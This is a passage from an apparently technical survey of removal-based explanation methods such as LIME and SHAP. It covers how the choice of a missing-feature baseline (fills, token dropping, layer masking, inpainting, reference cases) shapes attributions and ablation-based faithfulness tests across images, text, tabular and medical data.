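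With this removal rule, the transformer labelled the reduced flatworm pictures "flatworm" or, in one case, "sea slug". Its predictions were still spread evenly over the classes when half of each image was removed. It often kept its original answer when large parts were missing, and when its answer changed, the new one was related to the old. In the top-k test, the transformer's own explanation did best, followed by that of the same model trained with a different seed, while the ResNet-50 and random explanations changed few predictions. LIME's explanations were the same for every fill colour because the calculation doesn't use one, so this agreement is not evidence that they were right.

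Jain and colleagues also ran a test closer to what a developer might do. They removed the people from 21,634 photographs of everyday scenes and checked whether the models still identified the same other objects. The transformer's list of objects changed less than the convolutional network's.

Dropping tokens accounts for only part of the improvement, since the transformer also did much better than ResNet-50 when both received black squares. Dropping the tokens reduced the bias further. The experiments support the claim that token dropping greatly reduces missingness bias, but not the claim in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) that it is free of this bias. An ordinary vision transformer always sees the full set of tokens in training, so it isn't guaranteed to handle fewer. It apparently can, because retraining it with half of the tokens missing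 hardly changed its behaviour.

Token dropping is also coarse, because Jain and colleagues drop the whole token even if a segment covers only part of its square. Dropping a segment of 16 by 16 pixels that straddles four squares therefore removes 1,024 pixels instead of 256.

### Layer masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for a way to do something similar with convolutional networks, without retraining them. Their method, layer masking, sends the mask through the network alongside the image. At each convolutional layer, it works as follows:

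1. Set everything in the hole to zero, so that no original content gets through.
2. Fill a narrow strip just inside the hole with the averages of the neighbouring values, working inwards from the edge until the strip is as wide as the layer's filter.
3. Apply the filter.
4. Update the mask. An output stays on if at least one of the inputs beneath the filter was on.

The second step prevents the false edges that a solid colour creates. In the strip of sky, the missing pixel would get the average of its two neighbours, 0.8, and the filter would again return only zeros. Near the end, the network averages its values over the whole image. Layer masking divides that average by the share of the mask that is on, so that a large hole doesn't weaken every signal. If 40% of the positions are on and their average value is 5, the average over the whole image is 2, and dividing by 0.4 restores the 5.

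Balasubramanian and Feizi removed segments from ImageNet photographs in random order and recorded how ResNet-50's accuracy fell. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, which is roughly the average accuracy over every stage from the intact image to the empty one.

| Removal rule | Quick shift segments | SLIC segments | 16 × 16 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.395 | 0.347 | 0.181 |
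| Grey | 0.463 | 0.418 | 0.240 |
| Layer masking | 0.551 | 0.542 | 0.577 |

Layer masking did best throughout, but its advantage over blackening was much smaller for irregular segments, such as those produced by the SLIC algorithm, than for squares. The most striking results about crosswords and mazes come from squares, so they probably overstate the problem for LIME users who work with ordinary segments. Blackening squares at random even did more damage than blackening the most salient ones first (0.181 against 0.340). Scattered black squares hide less of the object but make the image look more like a maze.

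Layer masking also improved LIME's explanations by the measures Balasubramanian and Feizi used. On 512 photographs cut into squares, removing the 20 highest-ranked squares left an accuracy of 0.701 when LIME had used black, 0.609 with grey and 0.334 with layer masking. A lower figure suggests that LIME found squares that mattered more. The scores also matched the outline of the object better, though a classifier may have good reason to rely on the background. Transformers remained more robust than ResNet-50 with layer masking. Layer masking needs access to every layer of the model, so LIME loses the advantage of needing only inputs and outputs.

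### When the outline gives the object away

If you paint over a pair of sunglasses in black along its exact outline, it still looks like a pair of sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested how much a network benefits from such outlines. They painted a mask over the main object in each photograph and measured the network's accuracy. Then they cut the mask into four quarters, moved each quarter to the opposite corner and measured accuracy again. The rearranged mask covers the same area in the same colour but no longer has the object's shape. If a network does well with the intact mask and badly with the rearranged one, it is probably using the shape.

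For classes with a recognisable outline, such as sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy stayed much higher with black or grey masks than with layer masking. On average, layer masking had the lowest accuracy with the intact mask and the highest with the broken one, which suggests that it leaks the least information about the object's shape. The comparison is imperfect because moving the mask's quarters to break it can uncover parts of the object, as happened with pizzas and crates. The mask's colour could also cause errors. With a black mask, the network often misclassified prairie grouse as black grouse.

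Training with grey patches made ResNet-50 much less sensitive to grey fills, but for some classes it still used the outline of the filled region. An off state can therefore carry information even after a model has been trained on it.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the same leak can distort tests of explanations. If an explanation marks the left side of pictures of one class and the right side of pictures of another, the position of the removed pixels identifies the class, whatever the remaining pixels show.

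LIME's random masks prevent this in text but not in images, because image segments follow the object's edges. When a random mask switches off all of an object's segments and leaves its surroundings on, the object's silhouette appears in the altered copy. Square patches avoid most of this, but they produce the crossword pattern.

### Filling the gap with a generated picture

Generative infilling, also called inpainting, uses a second model to fill the gap with plausible content. It is the image version of averaging over substitute words, except that the explainer normally uses only one filling. Agarwal and Nguyen built it into LIME and two other explainers.

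One example shows why realism might help. A classifier gave a picture of a freight car a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered the probability to 0.391, while LIME's greying out of the background, which left the car visible, lowered it to 0.003. Taken at face value, these results would mean that the background mattered more than the car. When the removed areas were filled with generated content instead, the probability fell less in both cases, and it dropped substantially only when the car was completely gone. Across 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 2,000 photographs of places, explanations with infilling scored as well as or better than the originals on three common measures of accuracy, and they depended less on the explainer's settings.

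The results also depend on what is left of the image. The infilling model removed birds convincingly when given the background, but when it was given only the bird and had to fill in the background, it painted feathers and beaks across the scene. LIME switches off half of the segments on average, so many of its copies require this harder task. KernelSHAP gives an infinite weight to the completely empty image, for which the infilling model has to generate the whole picture. The baseline is then the classifier's output for that generated picture.

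Infilling can also undo the removal. Balasubramanian and Feizi note that if an explainer hides a dog's snout, the most likely filling is another snout. The snout's score would then be close to zero, just as "hot" got almost no credit when BERT put it back in front of "air balloons".

*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes infilled images as staying in-distribution, but a picture can look ordinary and still show something else. In *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?*, Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026) removed the centre of photographs, had versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion restore it, and compared captions for the original and restored pictures. "A man in a blue shirt" became a woman in a blue shirt, and a blue and white plane became "a blue truck with a tail". The captioning models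 could not distinguish the real parts from the generated ones. An attribution based on the first pair would compare a man with a woman, when the user had asked about the man's presence or absence.

Some researchers replace part of an image with content that contradicts the correct answer. Jojic, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, look for the regions that a model needs to answer a question about a picture. They reject blurring a region because that can preserve its meaning, and filling it with colour because that adds a new meaning. Instead, another model lists things that would make the correct answer false, and Stable Diffusion paints them in. On 50 pictures for which the method had found a region, the results overlapped well with regions that people had marked. But in counting questions, the method sometimes selected the empty background, because the generator could change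 the count by adding objects there.

### Models that read images and text

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and answer in words. An explainer can remove part of the picture and compare the meaning of the answers before and after. Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, removes whole objects, which another model finds in the picture. Masking an object along its outline leaves a silhouette, while masking it with a rectangle can hide neighbouring objects. Goldshmidt compromises by using a rectangle but leaving the neighbouring objects visible.

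Goldshmidt tested these masks with questions that each concerned one object and counted how often that object received the highest score. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, this happened 57.6% of the time with exact outlines, 53.2% with rectangles and 60.6% with the compromise. Rectangles changed the answers most but identified the right object least often, so a large effect doesn't show that a removal method is good. GPT-4o had also written the questions and chosen the "right" objects, and a model doesn't necessarily use the object a question is about to answer it.

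Vision-language models can also describe the mask as part of the scene. In *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning*, Chaturvedi, Nair and colleagues (2025) masked regions in 1,611 pictures and compared the models' written reasoning before and after. One picture showed a boy on a sofa in a forest, looking at a panda with a laptop. When a black rectangle covered the panda, the model took the rectangle for a television and concluded that the boy was watching it. The table shows how often the reasoning contained invented content and how often the answer changed, for regions that mattered to the question and for randomly chosen ones.

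| Model | Invented content: important region | Invented content: random region | Changed answer: important region | Changed answer: random region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 33.3% | 74.7% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 30.6% | 52.6% | 58.8% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 26.6% | 29.7% | 85.7% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 50.0% | 41.6% | 75.7% | 55.4% |

In every model, masking an important region changed more answers than masking an irrelevant one, as it should. How often the models invented things hardly followed this pattern, and Gemini invented more when the mask covered something irrelevant. This suggests that the models were often responding to the mask rather than to the loss of what it covered. The percentages are less reliable, because Chaturvedi and colleagues counted an answer as changed if it was less than 90% similar in meaning to the original, and they did not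 report how much the reasoning varied between two runs on the same intact picture.

Newer models differ in how they handle missing pictures. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, replaced the whole picture with black for 1,000 questions and nine models. In 47.8% of cases, the model refused to answer or pointed out that the picture was blank. In another 28.1%, the blank picture clearly affected the model's probabilities, but the model still made up an answer. The two Qwen3-VL models refused in 93% to 98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B answered in 72%. Within a generation, the larger model made up answers more often. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that models given no picture described one anyway, and that these descriptions looked no different from descriptions of real pictures.

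This affects any explainer that uses the empty input as its baseline. The attributions would explain the difference between an answer and a refusal for Qwen3-VL, and usually between an answer and a made-up answer for Pixtral. Refusing is better for users, but it shows that a black picture is far from neutral, since the model has detected that the picture is black.

Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, tested which removal rule comes closest to giving the model no picture. They asked Qwen3-VL-4B 100 questions about whether an object was present, removed every image token under each rule, and compared the model's answers with its answers to the questions alone. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers was 0.37 for an attention mask, about 1.4 for two rules that replace the tokens with a fixed list of numbers, 2.72 for black,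 3.14 for blur and 3.27 for grey. This test puts blur at a disadvantage because a blurred picture still holds information and should change the answer.

They then used SHAP to calculate how strongly each answer depended on language habits instead of the picture. The removal rule changed the average score, from −0.33 with the attention mask to −0.61 with average tokens, but it barely changed the order of the 100 questions, with rank correlations of at least 0.947. A researcher who wants to find the most suspect answers could therefore use any of the six rules. The rules may still disagree about which regions of a picture matter, because the score averages over regions. Users without access to a model's internals still have to paint over the picture.

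### Words and image regions compared

| | Words | Regions, convolutional network | Regions, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model read the reduced input? | Usually, because texts vary in length | Only if something fills the gap, or with layer masking | Yes, if the explainer can drop or mask tokens |
| Does the off state carry information? | Deletion adds no symbol but can change the meaning of the rest; special tokens can be unfamiliar | Yes: a colour, false edges, a blur or generated content | Little with dropped tokens; a painted fill still does |
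| Do position and shape leak? | Deletion moves the later words; a gap has no outline | Positions stay the same, but the outline can reveal the object | Positions stay the same, and the missing position codes could reveal an outline |
| Are the components natural units? | Mostly, though a model's tokens can split words | Seldom, because segments follow colours and edges | Seldom, because fixed squares cut across objects |
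| Can a person judge the result? | Usually, by reading it | Only partly: people ignore black squares that mislead the network, and may not notice generated content | Only partly, because the model receives a set of tokens, not a picture |

Much of the contrast between text and images comes from the models. Sokol and Flach attribute the advantage of text to classifiers that accept inputs of any length, and the experiments with photographs support this explanation. ResNet-50 and the vision transformer received the same pictures, but only ResNet-50 misclassified them as crossword puzzles. Text can lose its advantage with some models. BERT was trained with the MASK token, but for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma the token was much like a black square in a photograph.

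Changing the model does not remove the whole difference between images and text. Spaces mark where most English words begin and end, whereas objects in a photograph overlap, cast shadows and blend into the background. Whatever the model's architecture, someone has to decide whether a dog's shadow counts as part of the dog before the explainer can switch the dog off.

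## When an absent feature fits the task

Removing a dog and its shadow from an image tests how the model would label the scene if the dog had never been there, whereas removing only the dog leaves its shadow on the snow, in a scene that cannot exist. More generally, Sokol and Flach argue that the choice of components defines the question an explanation answers. So even when a model handles a reduced input well, comparing its outputs with and without a feature can be useless to the person who wanted the explanation if the comparison doesn't fit their task.

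### What can be absent

A reviewer could have left out any given word, so a review without "dull" is a text that somebody might have written. Deleting the word shows how the model would have scored that text, apart from any damage the deletion does to grammar and meaning.

A table can include features that some people lack, such as capital gain, alongside features that everyone has, such as age. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) explains an income model that uses both. Over 90% of the people in the data had no capital gain, so a zero in that column records a real absence. The paper examines the low score of a well-educated person who also had none. When the explainer drew replacement values evenly from the column's whole range, almost every replacement was a positive gain, so switching the feature off meant giving the person money. Capital gain then received an attribution of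 −0.79, nearly the whole explanation, compared with −0.03 under marginal removal.

Age has no value that means "none", so a lender can only test how the model would treat an applicant of a different age, such as 30 instead of 60. The lender changes the age, decides whether to reduce the years of employment too, and runs the model again.

An attribution does not show these choices. In a house-price example in *From Abstract to Actionable* (Xu, Chau and Burden, 2025), marginal removal gave the floor area of a 1,360-square-foot house a score of −$97,000, and conditional removal gave −$316,000. A seller cannot tell from either figure which floor area the explainer used for comparison.

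### Healthy tissue and possible molecules

A radiologist who imagines a scan without a lesion pictures healthy tissue in its place, not a black square. Generative infilling is meant to produce such an image, but Sokol and Flach caution that this kind of retouching mostly works when each segment is a self-contained object.

LIME's automatic segments often don't follow the outlines of the objects in an image. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which grew out of work with medical images, warns that LIME is unsafe for many of these images because its segments ignore what the image shows. It lets users select the segments themselves. But even a perfect outline can leave traces of the object outside it. A tumour can push aside the tissue around it, and a scan with only the tumour painted out would still show the displacement.

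Features are harder to remove in chemistry. A carbon atom in the middle of a chain holds two parts of a molecule together, so removing it leaves two fragments with broken bonds. Some models instead read a molecule as a list of substructures. Xu and colleagues represented polymers this way, with a one or a zero for whether each substructure is present. Any entry can be set to zero, but the entries depend on one another, so the resulting list may not describe a possible molecule. For example, no molecule matches a list with "contains oxygen" switched off and "contains a carbon–oxygen double bond" still on.

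Chemists usually ask what changes when one side group replaces another, rather than when a group is removed. In Xu and colleagues' example, HIV drugs of one type share a group of atoms they can't work without, and chemists vary the rest. This lets them compare two real molecules that have the same backbone but different side groups.

### When a missing value is evidence

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME with a picture of a doctor reading an explanation of a flu diagnosis. "Sneeze" and "headache" are evidence for flu, and "no fatigue" is evidence against it. If the explainer switches off "no fatigue", the record could mean that the patient is tired or that nobody asked about fatigue.

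In hospital data, the absence of a test can be informative. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes that doctors often order tests because they suspect something. *Biases in electronic health record data* (2018) reports that for 233 of 272 laboratory tests (86%), the mere presence of an order was associated with survival. For 118 of 174 tests (68%), the timing of the orders predicted survival better than the results did.

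Gaps are also more common in healthy people's records. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services, grouping the patients by a standard scale of physical health on which class 1 is healthy and class 4 is severely ill. Class 4 patients had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as class 1 patients.

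Suppose an imaginary model predicts the risk of death from a single blood test and accepts blanks. The risk is 0.02 if nobody ordered the test, 0.10 on average if somebody did, and 0.06 if the result was normal. A quarter of patients had the test. For a patient with a normal result, the attribution depends on what "off" means:

| Meaning of "off" | Output when off | Attribution of the normal result |
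|---|---|---|
| Nobody ordered the test | 0.02 | +0.04 |
| The patient had the test, but the result is unknown | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| The entry of a random patient, tested or not | 0.04 | +0.02 |

A doctor who wants to know whether the test result is reassuring needs the −0.04 value. The marginal rule (last row) gives a positive value instead, because most of the replacement patients were well enough not to need the test.

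Splitting the column into one for the test order and one for the result gives a clearer answer. If the test order comes first, it raises the risk from 0.02 to 0.10, a score of +0.08. The normal result then lowers the risk to 0.06, a score of −0.04.

Filling in the gaps before training doesn't necessarily remove this evidence. In the cancer study, patients rarely had all 39 laboratory values measured at once, so a separate model filled in the rest. The model that made the predictions still had partial access to information about which values had been measured.

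### Properties that belong to no component

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words. If a model scores them differently, the cause is the word order, which switching off a word can't remove. Sokol and Flach suggest using groups of neighbouring words as components, which keeps some of the order. But someone still has to rearrange the words to see what the model would do if the man bit the dog, because removing "bites man" doesn't show this.

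Counts cause a similar problem. Suppose a filter blocks any message containing "free" at least three times, and a message contains it five times. Because LIME removes all five copies together, it can find that "free" matters but not that the limit is three. If each copy were a separate component, each would have a Shapley value of 0.2, even though deleting any single copy changes nothing.

Overall brightness is harder to recognise, because the scores can look like a sensible map. Suppose a model's score for "night" is one minus the average brightness of the photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1. A segment covers a share $a$ of the picture and has brightness $b$, and the explainer fills it with grey of brightness $g$. The segment's attribution is then

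$$a(g-b).$$

With $g = 0.5$, a dark sky of brightness 0.1 that covers a fifth of the picture gets a score of +0.08. A floor of the same size and brightness would get the same score, but a user would probably conclude that the model looks for a dark sky. As with Ribeiro and colleagues' sepia photographs, the model is responding to a property of the whole picture. Brightening the entire photograph would test this directly.

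### Wafer maps, where zero has a meaning

In most photographs, no pixel value means "nothing here", but maps of silicon wafers have one that does. A wafer is a disc that holds many chips, and its map records which chips work. Zero marks the background outside the disc, and two other values mark working and defective chips. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained four networks to sort such maps into nine classes, such as "scratch", "edge ring" and "none".

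Jia and colleagues' test depends on the same choice of an off state as LIME and SHAP, although they used neither method for the main comparison. Each network had a heatmap, computed from its internals, that ranked the pixels by importance. They removed pixels starting with the highest-ranked and recorded the probability of the predicted class as they went. The deletion score is the average of these probabilities, and a low score is supposed to mean that the heatmap found the pixels that mattered. They ran the test on 198 maps, first replacing pixels with zero and then with a blurred version of their surroundings.

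| Network | Deletion score, zero | Deletion score, blur |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, a transformer that works in local windows | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with added attention | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, a convolutional network | 0.544 | 0.681 |

The small transformer was far ahead with zeros and third with blur, where ResNet18 came first. These figures come from one training run per network. Over three runs, the transformer averaged 0.211 with zeros, so its lead there was not due to chance.

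Jia and colleagues prefer zero to blurring for this data. Blurring a compact cluster of defects can leave enough of it for the network to recognise, which would penalise a heatmap that marks the right place. Blurring also creates values between "working" and "defective", which have no meaning. Jia and colleagues resized the maps with a method that avoids such values for that reason.

But zero is also an imperfect way to represent absence. It means "no wafer here", so replacing a defective chip with zero makes a hole in the disc. An engineer who asks which defects led to the label "scratch" would want to compare the map with one in which those chips work, which requires replacing them with the value for a working chip. Jia and colleagues compared only zero and blur. They also noticed that the transformer's heatmaps often highlighted the edge of the disc, probably because the network responds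 to the boundary between wafer and background. Holes create more of these boundaries, so part of the steep fall in probability may come from the holes themselves.

So even a fill with a clear meaning can be wrong for the question being asked. The ranking of heatmaps holds for the question "what if this part of the wafer were not there?" but may not hold for "what if these chips worked?".

### Deleting the question instead of the evidence

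A prompt for a language model contains sentences with different jobs. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, studied whether an open model can explain a closed one, and their results show why these jobs matter. They gave eleven models, including Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a passage containing the evidence. They deleted one sentence at a time from the whole prompt, including the question and the system prompt, which holds the general instructions. If $\ell$ is the log odds of "true" against "false", the attribution of sentence $i$ is

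$$\ell(\text{whole prompt}) - \ell(\text{prompt without sentence } i).$$

Chlenski and colleagues point out that deleting a passage sentence removes a piece of evidence, while deleting the question or an instruction removes the query or the task. They repeated the analysis on passage sentences alone. The table shows the median squared correlation over pairs of models, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

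| Comparison between two models | All sentences | Passage sentences only |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions in one model and the other | 0.451 | 0.404 |
| The same after shuffling | 0.175 | 0.017 |
| Size of the internal change in one model, size of the attribution in the other | 0.108 | 0.425 |

The second row shows that the distinction matters, although the first row hardly changes. Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position, in prompts with the same correct answer and the same answers from both models, so any agreement that remained could not come from what a sentence says. Over all sentences, 0.175 remained, more than a third of the original agreement. This came from the question, because deleting the question moves both models away from the answers they had given. Almost no agreement remained on passage sentences, so the 0.404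 is a cleaner measure of agreement about the evidence.

The last row changes the most. For open models, Chlenski and colleagues measured how far deleting a sentence shifted the model's final internal representation of the prompt. Across all sentences, the size of this shift was a weak predictor of the size of another model's attributions. The relationship was much stronger among the passage sentences alone. Pooling all the sentences hid this useful signal because deleting an instruction shifts the representation a great deal but barely changes the answer.

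These experiments deleted one sentence at a time. KernelSHAP would make the problem worse, because it also removes the question along with other sentences, and the passage sentences left in those copies have no question to answer. Its empty input would contain no task. The simplest repair is to keep the instructions and the question in every copy and treat only the passage sentences as components. The empty input is then the question without the passage, and the attributions explain how adding the passage changes the model's answer, which is probably what the user wanted to know.

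It can still be worth studying instructions by replacing them rather than removing them. On 400 items from ANLI, Chlenski and colleagues swapped the system prompt for ten alternatives and recorded how the log odds changed. These changes had an average squared correlation of only 0.092 between models, so the effect of a wording change on one model's answers is a poor guide to its effect on another's.

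### Comparing with a specified case

If describing a case "without" a feature has no useful meaning, the explainer can compare the case with another one. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) largely assumes that people who ask for an explanation have a contrasting outcome in mind. By default, SHAP chooses the contrast for them. Kumar and colleagues describe its scores as answers to the question "why this output rather than the average output?", and point out that there may be no real case with the average output.

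Merrick and Taly want the user to choose. A student with a B+ from automatic grading software should see a comparison with work that got an A−, not with every submission. In a test on LendingClub data, they explained why a model had given a high-income borrower a default risk of 0.28, which was too high for a loan:

| Comparison group | Average risk | Credit score | Address | Income | Recently opened accounts | Debt relative to income |
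|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Three of the five features seem to have played no part when the application is compared with all applicants, but they account for 0.07 of the difference when it is compared with the accepted ones. The second row is more useful to the borrower, who wants to know what set the application apart from the successful ones.

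The contrast matters even more in an audit. Merrick and Taly imagine a removal firm whose model hires only men who are good at lifting. Nine in ten applicants are men, and no woman in the data is a good lifter. For a man who gets the job, KernelSHAP gives 0.05 to his sex and 0.45 to his lifting, mainly because four in ten applicants are men who are not good lifters, and he differs from them only in lifting. If he is compared instead with a woman who lifts equally well, sex gets 1 and lifting gets 0. The auditor needs this second comparison, although no such woman is in the data. The most relevant comparison can therefore involve an unfamiliar input, and an auditor has to accept such inputs or look for better data.

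Averaging over a comparison group can also hide strong effects. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals in a prediction of 210, but it had the largest effect in over 60% of the individual comparisons. The hour raised the prediction against some reference cases and lowered it against others, and these effects mostly cancelled out in the average. Merrick and Taly suggest looking at the spread of attributions or grouping reference cases that give similar ones.

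Xu and colleagues go further and use a single reference case. Estate agents value a house by comparing it with a similar one that sold recently, and pairwise Shapley values apply the same idea through baseline removal, with the similar house as the reference. In one example, having 430 square feet less floor area than the reference house lowered the predicted price by $27,000, and having traffic noise two units lower raised it by $38,000. Anyone can check what these numbers refer to by comparing the two houses. The calculation took 0.08 seconds, compared with 1.83 seconds for marginal removal.

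The explanation covers only the differences between the two houses. If both stand in the same expensive suburb, the suburb gets a score of zero, however much it adds to the price. Comparing with a different house would change the scores, and an unusual house may have no good match. Xu and colleagues also caution that the scores don't show causes in the housing market. Even when both houses are real, the copies in between can be unrealistic, because they mix features of both. In the table with two columns that are always equal, comparing (1, 1) with (0, 0) still produces (1, 0).

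Xu and colleagues report that pairwise scores matched common sense more often than other scores did, for instance by giving extra floor area a positive value. This makes the scores easier to read but doesn't prove they are faithful to the model, which may have learned something that defies common sense.

A counterfactual explanation starts from the outcome the user wants and searches for the smallest change that produces it. For a loan that requires a predicted risk of at most $t$, the search is

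$$\min_{x'} D(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \le t,$$

where $x$ is the application, $x'$ is an altered version of it, and $D$ measures the size of the change. This suits the sender of the blocked message about a lottery prize. If either word is enough to trigger the filter, the search reports that both must go, and if the filter requires both, it reports that removing one will do.

A counterfactual doesn't divide the credit among all the features. It omits any feature that isn't part of the smallest change, even one that mattered a lot, and several equally small changes may exist. The search can also return an impossible change, such as becoming ten years younger, unless the user rules it out, and it can produce an input unlike any real case.

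### Questions to ask before switching features off

- Could a real case lack this component while the rest stayed the same? If every case has some value, as with age or floor area, choose the value to compare it with.
- What would a specialist take the "off" value to mean? An engineer reads zero on a wafer map as "no wafer", and a doctor may read a blank test result as "no reason to worry".
- Is the component evidence, or does it set the task? Keep questions and instructions on while testing the evidence.
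- Does the suspicion concern order, number or overall tone? Change that property directly.
- Which other features should change with this one? A younger applicant would have worked for fewer years, and a scan without the tumour would not show displaced tissue.
- Which other outcome does the person asking have in mind? Take the reference cases from there, and try a second set before relying on the scores.

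## Whether ablation tests can show that an explanation is right

A well-chosen reference case makes an explanation relevant, but the explanation can still be wrong about the model. It is hard to check because nobody knows in advance which features matter to the model. As Hooker and colleagues point out, anyone who did would not need an explainer. Most researchers therefore use an ablation test, in which they remove the features the explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's output falls. LIME and SHAP also work by removing features, so the test usually depends on the same assumption as the explanation.

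Comparing explanations with what people consider important is the obvious alternative to ablation tests, but it can mislead, as Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) explain in *RISE*. If a classifier recognises a car mainly by the road beneath it, a correct explanation would highlight the road and lose marks for missing the car. In *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) accordingly separate plausible explanations, which match what people highlight, from faithful ones. They call how to measure faithfulness an open question and offer ablation tests as a starting point.

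### Four tests built from the same outputs

Let $v(S)$ again be the model's output when only the components in $S$ are on. The output here is the probability of the class that the model predicts for the whole input. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ components, and let $T_k$ be the $k$ components that the explanation ranks highest. DeYoung and colleagues use two scores:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = v(N) - v(N \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = v(N) - v(T_k).$$

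Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when the top-ranked components are switched off, so a high score is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only those components are left on, so a low score is good, despite the name. To handle texts of different lengths, DeYoung and colleagues compute each score for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results.

Petsiuk and colleagues remove pixels in order of importance, or add them in that order, and measure the area under the resulting curve. With one component per step, this is roughly

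$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} v(N \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} v(T_k).$$

A good explanation has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. With the same removal rule and the same values of $k$, average comprehensiveness equals $v(N)$ minus the deletion score and average sufficiency equals $v(N)$ minus the insertion score, so the four measures amount to two tests.

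Those two tests can disagree. Suppose a model gives an empty text a 0.5 probability of being negative. It adds 0.3 if the text contains "dull", "lifeless" or both, and 0.15 if it contains "overlong". The text "dull, lifeless, overlong" scores 0.95. One explanation names only "dull" and another names only "overlong".

| Explanation | Output without the word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Output with only the word | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
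|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| "overlong" | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

"Overlong" scores better on comprehensiveness and "dull" scores better on sufficiency. Both results are correct. "Dull" is the stronger evidence on its own, but it is redundant because "lifeless" has the same effect. The Shapley value of each of the three words is 0.15, so SHAP would rank them equally, and its test score would depend on how the software broke the tie.

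Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals are possible between any two of three common measures. The third is infidelity, the average squared difference between the output change that the attributions predict and the actual change. They argue that no measure is the correct one, because each treats the explanation as a different claim about the model. Sufficiency treats it as a claim to identify enough evidence for the prediction, and comprehensiveness treats it as a claim to identify the evidence the prediction needs.

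### When the test and the explainer share a removal rule

Every term in these formulas and in the Shapley formula is a value of $v$, which the removal rule determines. If the test uses the explainer's removal rule, it checks the explanation against the same kind of output that produced it.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion tests in the same paper as their own removal-based explainer, RISE. RISE darkens random parts of a picture and scores each pixel by the classifier's average output over the copies in which that pixel stayed visible. For the deletion test, they also replaced pixels with a constant value. They chose this over blurring because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, and they wanted "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". For the insertion test, they started from a blurred picture because an oval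 patch on a plain background might look like a balloon. These are sensible engineering choices, but a fill that fools the classifier quickly may do so for reasons unrelated to the missing content.

The first results in *ERASER* raise the same question about LIME. DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with explanations based on gradients and attention weights. LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six of the seven datasets. On e-SNLI, its comprehensiveness was 0.437, compared with 0.180 for gradients, 0.105 for attention and 0.081 for random scores. LIME and the tests both delete words, while the other two methods remove nothing. These scores therefore can't show whether LIME found better words or benefited from using the same operation as the tests.

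Pham and colleagues designed an experiment that can. They explained BERT-based classifiers by removing one word at a time, using four removal rules. They then scored the explanations with two versions of the deletion test, where lower scores are better. Both versions removed up to 20% of the words, starting with the most important. One deleted the words, and the other replaced each with BERT's most likely suggestion.

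| Task and test | Averaging over BERT's substitutes | Padding token | Unknown-word token | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, test deletes words | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | **0.424** |
| Film reviews, test replaces words with BERT | **0.492** | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| e-SNLI, test deletes words | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | **0.251** |
| e-SNLI, test replaces words with BERT | **0.282** | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |

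When the test deleted words, explanations made by deletion ranked first and those made by averaging over BERT's substitutes ranked last. Averaging ranked first when the test used BERT to replace words instead. Its lead was small on film reviews, but the same reversal appeared on e-SNLI, and on film reviews when RoBERTa supplied the words. The researchers who proposed averaging had reported scores only from the BERT test and had not compared their method with plain deletion. Pham and colleagues say this bias toward explanations that remove words the same way the test does extends in principle to insertion, sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

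The bias arises with words like "hot" in "hot air balloons". This word got a score near zero because BERT put it back. BERT does the same when the test removes "hot", so the output hardly changes. The test then appears to confirm that "hot" was unimportant, regardless of how much the classifier relied on it.

A deletion test that removes features by the same rule as LIME can still reveal when LIME's summary fits the model's outputs badly, as it did for "not good". It cannot reveal that the outputs themselves were a poor guide. If the test uses a different rule, a low score could come from either problem.

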